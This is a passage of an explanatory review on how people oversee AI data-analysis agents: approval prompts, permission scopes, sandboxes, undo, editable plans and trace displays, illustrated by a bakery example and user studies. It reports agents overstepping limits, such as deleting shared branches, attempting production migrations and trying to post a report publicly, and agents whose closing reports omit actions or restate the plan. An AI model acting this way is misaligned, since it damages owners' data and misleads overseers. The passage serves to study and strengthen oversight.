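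Users can also stop a run with the red icon in Genie Code or the stop button that Jupyter AI has added, which works for any of its assistants. Snowflake's *Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop* explains how to interrupt a stuck cell or restart the kernel. However, the user has to be watching, and a Genie Code chat keeps working in the background when the user switches to another chat.

### How often people approve

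The most detailed figures on approval come from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users are much more critical when Claude presents a plan, and reject 39% of them. (Reviewing a plan's content is a different task from approving an action.)

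Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval. These rules are often broad enough to allow any Python script. CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, relays another Anthropic finding that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of their oversight now happens while the agent is working instead of before each action.

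An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 3% of prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, and so will someone who refuses 3% at random.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

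The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. Someone protecting her own database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a good result for the classifier. On actions from real work, the classifier did somewhat worse. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for a person who approves every action carefully.

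The classifier also did better in a comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and people who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work.

Comparable figures for notebook agents are hard to find, so applying this to data analysis is partly guesswork. Notebook prompts are also repetitive, so approval rates are probably high. An analyst whose agent only reads data has less to lose by clicking through them. But even an attentive user would struggle to catch a wrong conclusion from the prompts. Most testers in the experiment approved commands that were plainly dangerous. A join on order number looks like any other join, and the prompt doesn't show that order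 numbers restart every January.

### Limits that work when nobody reads the code

A read-only credential lets its holder query a database but not change it. If the agent had only this credential, its attempt to delete the records of returned tins would fail with an access error, even if the owner had approved the deletion.

The difficulty is that agents usually work through the analyst's own account. Genie Code can do only what its user may do, but if she may delete rows, so may the agent. In September 2026 Snowflake released restricted session scopes, which set a ceiling that applies only while an agent is active. If $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of operations open to the user and $P_{\text{scope}}$ the set that the scope allows, the agent can perform only

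$$P_{\text{agent}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{scope}}.$$

Kawabata (2026) tested the feature in *Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, with one database standing in for production and another serving as a sandbox. Without a scope, CoCo carried out all seven test statements, including one that added a row to the production table and one that created a table in the production database. Kawabata then set a scope that allowed reading everywhere and writing only in the sandbox. CoCo could still read the production table, but Snowflake blocked both changes to production. The same statements succeeded when the same user ran them by hand in a worksheet.

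The scope also prevented CoCo from creating a new table in the sandbox, which Kawabata wanted to allow. Permission to write data doesn't include permission to create tables, so he had to add a second permission. He also told CoCo to switch to a more powerful role and clicked Allow on every dialog that appeared. Snowflake still blocked the switch, because clicking Allow can't override this kind of limit.

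Row permissions restrict which records an account can see, and column permissions restrict which fields. A masking rule can hide customers' email addresses from an agent while leaving them visible to the analyst, and the agent can still count the customers. These rules protect privacy, but they can cause silent errors. If the agent's account can see only one branch's rows, a query for total sales will run normally and return only that branch's sales. Whoever sets the restriction should tell the analyst about it.

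Reading data can also expose it to others, which a read-only credential does not prevent. According to Databricks' *Genie Code*, the product sends table names, column names and code to the language model, as well as samples of the data if the customer has enabled models from outside partners.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what code can reach. VS Code's sandbox restricts the files and network addresses available to terminal commands, and it still applies when the user has turned off every approval prompt, but it doesn't cover every tool. A notebook cell runs in the kernel, where it can open files in the workspace, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a sandbox for terminal commands contains it. Snowflake runs CoCo in a sandbox in the browser, but not in the desktop or command-line version. marimo pair can work on a notebook hosted by marimo, which keeps the agent's Python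 off the analyst's machine.

Isolation also has to cover the network. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, but an environment with no route to the public internet would have blocked it without relying on a classifier. If a sandbox contains a password for the live database, the database is still exposed even though the laptop is protected.

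Spending needs its own limit. Snowflake's session scopes always allow the agent to use computing power, so an agent with read-only access can still run an expensive query repeatedly. Databricks began charging for Genie Code by usage in July 2026. Each user gets a free monthly allowance, and account administrators can set budgets.

None of these limits would have corrected the 10.8% figure, because the agent only needed to read two tables that the owner was allowed to read, at little cost. A fresh environment for each question would have cleared the leftover filter but not fixed the other faults.

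### What undo restores

Most undo buttons in notebooks restore the document. CoCo shows Keep and Undo beside each cell the agent has written. Hex saves a version of the project whenever the user starts a new conversation with the agent. Deepnote shows the code before and after a run and lets the user reverse all the changes from that run at once. It also has an Ask mode in which the agent can't edit anything.

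Undoing an edit to a notebook cell doesn't necessarily undo what the cell did. If the cell filtered a table, the table may stay filtered in the kernel's memory until the user restarts the kernel and reruns the whole notebook.

Restarting or rerunning a notebook doesn't reverse changes to a database. If a cell deleted rows from the returns table, undoing the cell removes the code but doesn't restore the rows. This is worse than doing nothing, because the notebook no longer shows why the rows are missing. If the code is left in, rerunning the notebook will repeat the deletion.

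Restoring data requires a saved copy, or software that records each change in a form it can reverse. In Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, the agent proposes each new document for a searchable collection, waits for approval and can roll back a save that turns out to be wrong. More simply, an analyst can let the agent change a copy of the table, then check the copy before replacing the original.

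Likewise, the stop button prevents the next step but doesn't reverse the ones already finished. If an agent is updating prices one branch at a time, stopping it after the third leaves three branches with new prices and the rest with old ones.

### The deleted branches

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents did more than its employees wanted. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another incident, an agent attempted to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live production system.

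A prompt could have prevented the deletion if it had listed the branches and shown that they were on the shared server, and if the user had read it. The approval figures give little reason to expect that the user would have. Anthropic says its classifier would now block such a deletion, because the request was vague and the action irreversible. But most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined are similar cases, in which it detects the danger but treats a loose remark by the user as consent. In one example, the user asked to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

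An account without permission to delete branches on the server would have stopped the agent, however anyone interpreted the request. Kawabata's arrangement of reading from production and writing only to a sandbox would likewise have blocked the migration on the production database. Programmers can often recover a deleted branch, because a colleague is likely to have a copy. The bakery has only one copy of its returns table, so its owner should set up a read-only account before she asks the agent her first question.

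## Editing the plan, the assumptions and the steps

The bakery's owner has to change the analysis itself to correct the 10.8% return rate. In a chat window, she can only type another message and hope the agent changes the right thing. Other interfaces divide the analysis into parts she can edit, such as a plan, a list of assumptions or a single step.

Suppose the agent had listed its assumptions before it calculated the rate:

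- Each row in the returns table is one returned order.
- Order numbers are unique.
- The orders table contains all of November's orders.
- Customers have finished returning November's orders.

The owner could correct the first assumption at once, because she knows that each row is a tin. She might remember that order numbers restart every January, and on 5 December she would probably question the last assumption. But she would most likely accept the third, because her file contains every order and she might not know that an old filter removed the wholesale orders from the table in the kernel's memory. She also couldn't correct an assumption that the agent had left off the list.

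### Stepwise and Phasewise

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) built two interfaces of this kind for *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They first watched how 15 people who regularly analysed data used ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code in a notebook. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 106 were attempts to steer the analysis, including 36 that corrected an assumption the AI had made.

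Participants had to search long replies for these assumptions. The replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and a typical conversation had 20 of them, so people lost track. They also wanted an undo button. Without one, a participant told ChatGPT to ignore the earlier data cleaning and "do it from scratch".

The first interface, Phasewise, divides the analysis into three phases. It first lists the columns it has selected as relevant, its assumptions about each, and its assumptions about the output. The user can edit the assumptions, add a missing column, or view a column's most common values. Phasewise then writes an editable plan in plain language, with some optional steps. Finally, it writes and runs the code.

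Stepwise proposes and works through one subgoal at a time. For each one, it lists assumptions paired with actions, and writes the code only after the user has had a chance to change them. For the return rate, it might pair "one row per returned order" with "join the tables on order number". If the owner changes the assumption, Stepwise should write different code for that step.

Both systems keep the old version of the analysis as a separate branch when the user changes an earlier part. They also have a side panel where users can ask about a line of code or query the data without interrupting the main analysis.

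Editing an assumption does not guarantee that the code will change. The software passes the edited text to the language model, and the model, GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023, sometimes ignored the edit. Newer models probably follow such edits more reliably, but the owner would still need to check that the code had changed.

### More control, similar results

Kazemitabaar and colleagues then compared the two systems with a chat version. Eighteen people proficient in Python completed two tasks on each. The researchers had altered the datasets so that every task contained two problems, and all three systems failed each task ten times out of ten without human help. One task was Gu and colleagues' search for top-rated Nivea products, made harder by a messy ratings column.

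When participants said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if a problem remained. The completion rates therefore include tasks finished with hints, so the number of hints is a better measure of what people missed.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed in 15 minutes, of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

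The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and there were too few incomplete tasks to compare. Participants using Stepwise needed the fewest hints, but they also left the most tasks incomplete, and those who ran out of time had no chance to declare a wrong answer. Across the 108 attempts, participants declared a faulty analysis finished 31 times, although the researchers had told them they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

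The questionnaire responses were much more favourable. Participants felt significantly more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with chat, and found it easier to intervene and to verify the results, though the difference for verification was only just significant. They did not find the AI easier to steer overall, nor did they feel more successful. They also felt more overwhelmed by the information in Phasewise than in chat.

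Editable assumptions may not fully explain these ratings. Phasewise and Stepwise also let people edit the code and query the data on the side, which the chat version did not. Participants ran 82 side queries, about three-quarters of them to understand the data. One participant plotted a column to choose a better cutoff for outliers. Looking at the data this way doesn't require a list of assumptions, and it can expose mistakes that such a list would miss.

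Still, one participant said that being able to edit assumptions made them more critical, whereas in chat they would "just go with it". Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe the result as perceived control and say that future work should measure actual control.

### Where PISTA pauses, and what an edit changes

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel add-in that carries out an analysis in steps and waits for the user after each one. The team designed it after testing a simpler prototype on eight people. Participants liked following the agent's work, but found very small steps tedious and large ones hard to check. Five hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what else would change.

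Before starting, PISTA shows an editable list of requirements and decisions, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses in two situations:

- The agent has changed the data or a calculation, for example by adding a formula.
- The agent has made a decision that affects later steps, such as summarising the data in a pivot table instead of with formulas.

PISTA bundles all the smaller operations behind such a change into one step. At each pause, the side panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of each cell. The panel also suggests questions to ask and changes to consider.

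In PISTA, the user can correct the current step without repeating the whole request. If no later step depends on the edit, as when someone asks for more decimal places, PISTA leaves the rest of the spreadsheet unchanged. Otherwise, it creates a new branch, regenerates the dependent steps and keeps the original branch for comparison.

In the bakery, the agent might select November's orders, match them to the returns and calculate the share. It would get 8.7% starting from the full set of orders. If the owner edited the matching step so that each order counted once, PISTA would recalculate the share as 6.0% in a new branch. She could click back to the old branch to see what her correction changed.

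But regenerating the later steps gives her more to check, including steps she had already accepted. When users of Phasewise and Stepwise changed something near the top, the system regenerated everything below it and dropped any corrections they had made there. Some participants avoided early edits for this reason, and one didn't want to "read everything every time" they made a small change.

An alternative is to revise only the part of the plan that the user selects. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,150 damaged plans for teams of AI agents, giving a language model an instruction for repairing each one. When the model could revise only the selected part, the other steps stayed unchanged. But when the researchers ran the repaired plans for a subset of arithmetic problems, only 54.5% gave the right answer, compared with 84.0% when the model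 rewrote the whole plan. Letting the model read the full plan while still restricting what it could change raised the share of right answers from 54.5% to 65.7%.

Local repairs did especially badly when the plan needed an extra step. Only 12.8% of them gave the right answer, compared with 86.0% of full rewrites. An extra step has to connect with the steps around it. If the bakery's agent adds a step that removes refunds but a later step still sums the original table, the total won't change. PISTA regenerates later steps, which is a sensible precaution against this even though it requires extra checking.

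### Taking part compared with reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight of AI agents requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. They base this on a study of 16 people, mostly graduate students and the rest financial analysts. Each participant completed one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that did all the work at once and wrote a summary. Each task had five requirements, and the work included looking up values from another sheet and removing duplicates. Both versions ran on Google's Gemini models, mainly Gemini 3.0 Flash.

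| Average | PISTA | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points in participants' explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The paper gives two different averages for prompts with PISTA and doesn't explain the difference. It may be that only one includes edits to single steps. Either way, participants sent fewer and much shorter prompts, because they could correct a step without describing the whole task again.

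Participants using PISTA also explained the agent's work in more detail. After each task, the researchers asked what the agent had done and why, then counted the points participants made about steps, reasons, formulas, errors and particular cells. The difference was statistically significant, and it matters to anyone who has to justify a spreadsheet to others. But PISTA had just shown participants its own explanations, and repeating one would raise the count even if the participant couldn't have spotted a mistake in it.

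The accuracy figures give the conclusion little support. Success differed by 0.03, or 0.15 of one requirement out of five, and participants left nearly half the requirements unmet with either version. They found about one extra issue in every three sessions with PISTA, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the count includes issues the software detected. A study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, so taking part in the analysis may still help. The evidence so far is mostly that people understood more and preferred working this way.

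The stripped-down version was also a weak example of reviewing afterwards, because it gave participants a summary without PISTA's step-by-step explanations and formulas. A fairer test would let the agent finish and then show the reviewer the same explanations and formulas. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether participants benefited from being present during the work or from having better information about it.

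Taking part also made people trust the agent more, which Sabouri and colleagues count as a benefit. One participant said that, because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Another checked by hand and still found their trust increased. But PISTA's results were hardly more accurate than the other version's, so little justified the extra trust. Only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas, the most direct way to check a calculation.

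A participant in the Stepwise study similarly said they felt less need to validate the result because they had inspected each step. That is reasonable if the inspections were good enough to catch the mistakes, but if they weren't, the user has also skipped the final check that might have caught them.

### Plans that look right

Approving a plan once, before the work starts, takes less time than approving every step. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that shows the user an editable plan and acts only after the user accepts it. Effort spent on planning is meant to save effort later and reduce the need for close monitoring, but this depends on users recognising a bad plan.

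*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting alarms. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Three of its plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

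The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. Because the agent could perform only one action per step, the unedited plan always failed. Yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got the right result, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule and they had a button for splitting a step.

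The other flawed plans are weaker evidence. The researchers counted anyone who trusted an imperfect plan as mistaken, but one of those plans, for a credit card payment, led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was fairly reasonable.

People also made good plans worse. The three good plans started with the top score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when left alone and 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not the actions.

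Correcting the agent's actions helped more consistently, though mainly on one task. When the agent had to book a trip, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, success on this task rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the actions. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

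These tasks were errands, but data analysis presents the same difficulty. "Match the returns to the orders" looks sensible in a plan whether or not the order numbers restart every January. Once the agent has run that step, the owner can at least see that 1,000 orders have become 1,030 rows.

Many people also leave a plan unchanged. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 spreadsheet users tried a planning mode for an Excel agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent asked clarifying questions, then proposed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Only 10 participants changed the first plan at all, and 2 edited it directly in its panel, though 14 praised the option to do so.

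Each participant also did a similar task without the planning mode, and the finished spreadsheets had much the same contents either way. With planning, participants took slightly longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8) but needed fewer rounds of correction afterwards. Most preferred the planning mode, although those analysing data were more ambivalent than those building a budget or schedule. The tasks were open-ended, such as choosing a film from a dataset, so the study couldn't measure whether planning made answers more accurate. Microsoft has since added the feature to Excel Copilot.

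Participants were far more willing to answer questions than to edit plans, and they directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions. The bakery's owner would probably answer "Is each row an order or a tin?" immediately, but she might miss an assumption about it in the fourth line of a plan.

### Few large steps or many small ones

Large steps give the analyst an overview, fewer interruptions and a quicker result, but they hide more decisions. "Clean the price column" could mean correcting spelling or applying a cutoff that removes every wedding cake from the data. Kumar and colleagues kept such details out of their plans to make them easy to read. Some Phasewise users couldn't tell from a plan how the AI would calculate something, so they ran the code to find out.

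Small steps make individual mistakes easier to find and correct. Stepwise users liked considering only a few lines at a time, and several said this prompted them to think about edge cases. But some disliked not knowing what would come next. An analyst who can't see the later steps may also approve an early one without realising what depends on it.

Small steps may also demand more attention than people can sustain. He, Kim and colleagues watched 13 people repair agents' plans in sessions of roughly one to three hours. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later accepted outputs that merely looked plausible. (Anthropic's testers likewise refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.) Extra tools for revising selected parts of a plan and for merging or splitting steps didn't improve accuracy, and participants produced slightly better plans with the basic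 tools.

The trade-off comes down to two probabilities:

$$P(\text{catch the fault}) = P(\text{read the step properly}) \times P(\text{catch it} \mid \text{read properly}).$$

Smaller steps tend to make a fault easier to spot when the analysis's owner reads the faulty step properly, but they also make her less likely to read that step properly. Suppose an analysis has 24 small steps, one of them faulty, and she would spot the fault 60% of the time if she read that step properly. If she reads only a third of the steps properly, her chance of catching it is 20%. If the agent instead combines them into four larger steps and she reads all four properly, her chance rises to 30% even if she would spot the fault only 30% of the time in a longer step. With other numbers, the smaller steps would give her the better chance, and none of these studies measured the two probabilities separately.

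PISTA divides the work by importance instead of length, so that the user sees the decisions rather than every operation. In the bakery example, a pause would be useful when the agent matches the returns to the orders, but not when it widens a column. The difficulty is that the agent itself has to recognise which steps matter.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a first attempt without interruption, then giving the user many places to inspect and change it. Several of their participants wanted to work this way because they found it easier to react to a result than to a plan. This approach suits an analysis that only reads data, where a wrong first attempt does no damage. But the owner would need a reason to start inspecting, and a return rate of 10.8% doesn't look obviously wrong.

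## Ways of showing the agent's work

If the owner does decide to inspect the 10.8%, what she finds will depend partly on how the interface presents the agent's work. The agent leaves a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and intermediate results. Some interfaces display the trace as it is. Others condense it into a summary with several levels of detail, draw the analysis as a graph, or link a chart to the code that produced it. Each display would help her with a different fault in the return rate:

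| Display | What she sees | What it leaves out | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every message, piece of code and output, in order | Any sign of which steps matter | The filter left over from an earlier question, if she scrolls back far enough |
| Layered summary | A title for each stage, which expands into more detail | The code and settings, until she expands it fully | The decision to count rows instead of orders |
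| Dataflow graph | A box for each operation, with the size of the table before and after | What the rows mean, and any step the agent should have taken but didn't | The join that turned 800 orders into 830 rows |
| Link from a chart | The code behind a mark she makes on the chart | Faults that leave the chart looking normal | Orders matched to last year's returns |

### Raw traces and closing reports

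The main advantage of a raw trace is that it is complete. A trace of the whole session would still contain the cell with the leftover filter, even though that cell is gone from the notebook. But the cell would be hard to find among the other steps. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 traces of agents that browse the web and labelled the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. The traces had an average of 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loads, scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts.

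Their tool uses a language model to pick out the pages that support an answer, and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. A user can then see, for example, that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong location. In a study of 14 people, the tool reduced time and effort on the tasks that participants completed correctly. But it found only 86% of the pages the researchers labelled as relevant, so someone who looks only at its selection will sometimes miss a relevant page.

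A trace can also contain evidence of a mistake that no one uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

Many people skip the trace and read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions. The agents mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to infer the kinds of action taken from the message alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

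A report can reasonably leave things out, since one that listed every action would just be another trace. But the reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the session later needed human correction, so readers can't treat a thin report as a warning of trouble. The reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely as the agent's actions departed further from it. If the bakery's owner had approved a plan to count each order once and the agent counted rows instead, its report might still describe the approved plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how often agents' claims are false, because the AI judge they used to check them disagreed with a human reader on 44 of 99 claims.

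### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI unmodified. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. Participants said the trace was wordy, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. In a different task, one participant read in the log that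 the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished answers with them:

- A flowchart of the agent's main actions.
- A short text with links from its claims to screenshots.
- A specification, which lists the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent made.

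When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so these differences are only a rough guide. Participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. A step such as "Match returns to orders" would look reasonable in a flowchart even if the answer was wrong.

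For the final study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. The marks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check. Each participant judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

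| | Ordinary trace | New design | Effect size $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size, Hedges' $g$, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This puts seconds and confidence ratings on a common scale. For two separate groups of judgements, with averages $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a pooled standard deviation $s$, it is approximately

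$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

The term in brackets corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. When participants missed an error, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new design, and the standard deviation was about 1.34 points. Dividing one by the other gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. (For the comparisons across all answers, they used a version of the formula for paired data.)

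Both effects look large, but the estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.65 effect includes zero, so the new design may not have sped up error finding. The interval for the 0.85 effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary trace to 77.1% with the new design, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, but participants didn't catch more errors. The averages reported for each group of answers imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. The new design also made participants more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed.

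Some of this probably applies to data analysis. In the aquarium example, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, and only two participants noticed. An agent that assumes each row of a returns table is an order makes a similar mistake, and a list of the agent's assumptions could help people catch either one. A reasonable process also appeals to analysts. Those in Gu and colleagues' study felt reassured when the AI took the steps they would have taken.

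Data analysis also differs from these web tasks. Participants could open the website and do the task themselves, and many did, which may have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces. Redoing a data analysis usually takes longer, so a good display might matter more there. Evidence on the web, such as a ticket price, often fits in one screenshot, but a screenshot of the orders table wouldn't show that order numbers restart every January. An analyst can get a definite answer by running code to look for repeated order numbers, so an interface for data analysis can offer checks to run as well as evidence to read.

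### Five levels of summary

MUSE offers both. It is a second AI system that reads a data science agent's log as the agent works, divides it into stages such as cleaning the data or training a model, and describes each stage at five levels. If it were following the bakery's agent, the stage that calculates the return rate might look like this:

| Level | What it contains | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
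| L1 | Title | Calculate return rate |
| L2 | Short summary | Matched returns to orders and found that 10.8% came back |
| L3 | List of substeps | Join the tables, mark returned orders, calculate the share |
| L4 | Detailed actions and settings | Join on order number, keep unmatched orders, divide by number of rows |
| L5 | Code, commands and outputs | The code itself and a table of 830 rows |

The owner could spot the mistake at L4 or L5, but she has no reason at L2 to look further, so MUSE also attaches warnings to suspicious stages. *MUSE* gives the example of a sales forecast in which the agent deleted every row with a blank value, removing the early history of each product in each store. The user can ask why the warning appeared, choose a repair from a short list, or drag the stage into the chat and ask about it.

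The user can also highlight a result and select "Help me verify". MUSE suggests some checks, then writes and runs a script for the one the user picks, without changing the analysis. In the example, a sales manager checks a score of 0.9296 for how well the model's predictions match actual sales. He has it recalculated, gets the same number and feels reassured. But recalculating confirms only the arithmetic, so the user has to pick a check that could prove the result wrong. For the bakery's 10.8%, a script that divided 90 by 830 again would give the same figure, but one that checked for repeated order numbers after the join would expose a fault.

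The study of MUSE divided 15 people into three groups of five, each with a different interface. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. One group used MUSE, and another saw only raw logs. The third had a layered summary based on Sheng, Lin and colleagues' *DiLLS* (2026), a tool that helps developers diagnose failures in multi-agent systems. DiLLS explains what the agents did, while MUSE explains the stages of the analysis. The third group also received warnings from the same detector that MUSE uses, but had to make any repairs without MUSE's help.

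| | Raw logs | Layered summary | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, of 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Average confidence in the results | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Average number of warnings resolved | No warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Participants were significantly faster with MUSE than with raw logs. They were not significantly faster with MUSE than with the layered summary, and the success rates for those two were the same. Both groups had summaries as well as warnings, so the study can't show how much each helped. It is also unclear how much the verification scripts helped, since participants used them only five times in ten tasks.

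People's confidence did not match their success rates. People with the layered summary succeeded as often as MUSE users but were less than half as confident. They were also less confident than people with raw logs, who failed half their tasks.

A task counted as successful if the participant produced a working analysis in time and the experimenters found no mistakes in its main steps. All seven failures took the full 30 minutes, so the success rates mostly reflect whether people finished in time. Because no one handed in a faulty analysis early, believing it was right, the results provide little evidence about whether MUSE would prevent that.

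### Graphs that follow the data

A visual display can make a long log easier to understand. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a coding agent's ordinary logs with VibeTrace, a visual display of the agent's traces. With VibeTrace, participants were faster and more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. But participants who were asked where the error was could infer that there was one, while the bakery's owner has to check the agent's work without knowing whether it contains an error.

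The most natural way to show data analysis is a graph that follows the tables from one operation to the next. *WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat tool that draws such a graph while GPT-4 writes the code. The tool finds common operations in the code, such as filtering, sorting and merging, and draws each as a box that shows its settings. It then runs the code line by line and adds the size of each table to the graph. Small table icons, drawn taller for tables with more rows, move along the links between boxes. RADAR keeps similar details in its execution records, but has a program check them.

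In the paper's example, a lecturer merges a table of students with a table of their scores and sees that the number of rows has dropped. She corrects the matching column in the merge box and reruns the code. The bakery owner could similarly see 800 orders enter a box and 830 rows come out. WaitGPT also links a table to its earlier appearances in the conversation, which might lead the owner back to the filter that removed the wholesale orders.

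The graph can show only what the software recognises. If the AI writes its own function to transform a column, the box is labelled "lambda function", with no details. One participant asked what would happen if the AI made a mistake in a setting that the graph didn't show.

Xie and colleagues tested WaitGPT on 12 postgraduate students. Each student judged whether ten analyses were correct, half with the graph and half with only the code and its comments. Six of the analyses contained a fault:

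| Fault | Correct judgements with graph | Correct judgements with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Missed a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missed a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Failed to remove duplicates (two analyses) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 24 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The whole difference between the two groups comes from the analysis with the sorting fault. On the other five analyses, each group made 19 correct judgements. Sorting numbers as text can put 900 above 1,200, which is easy to see in the data, and participants with the graph could click to open the table.

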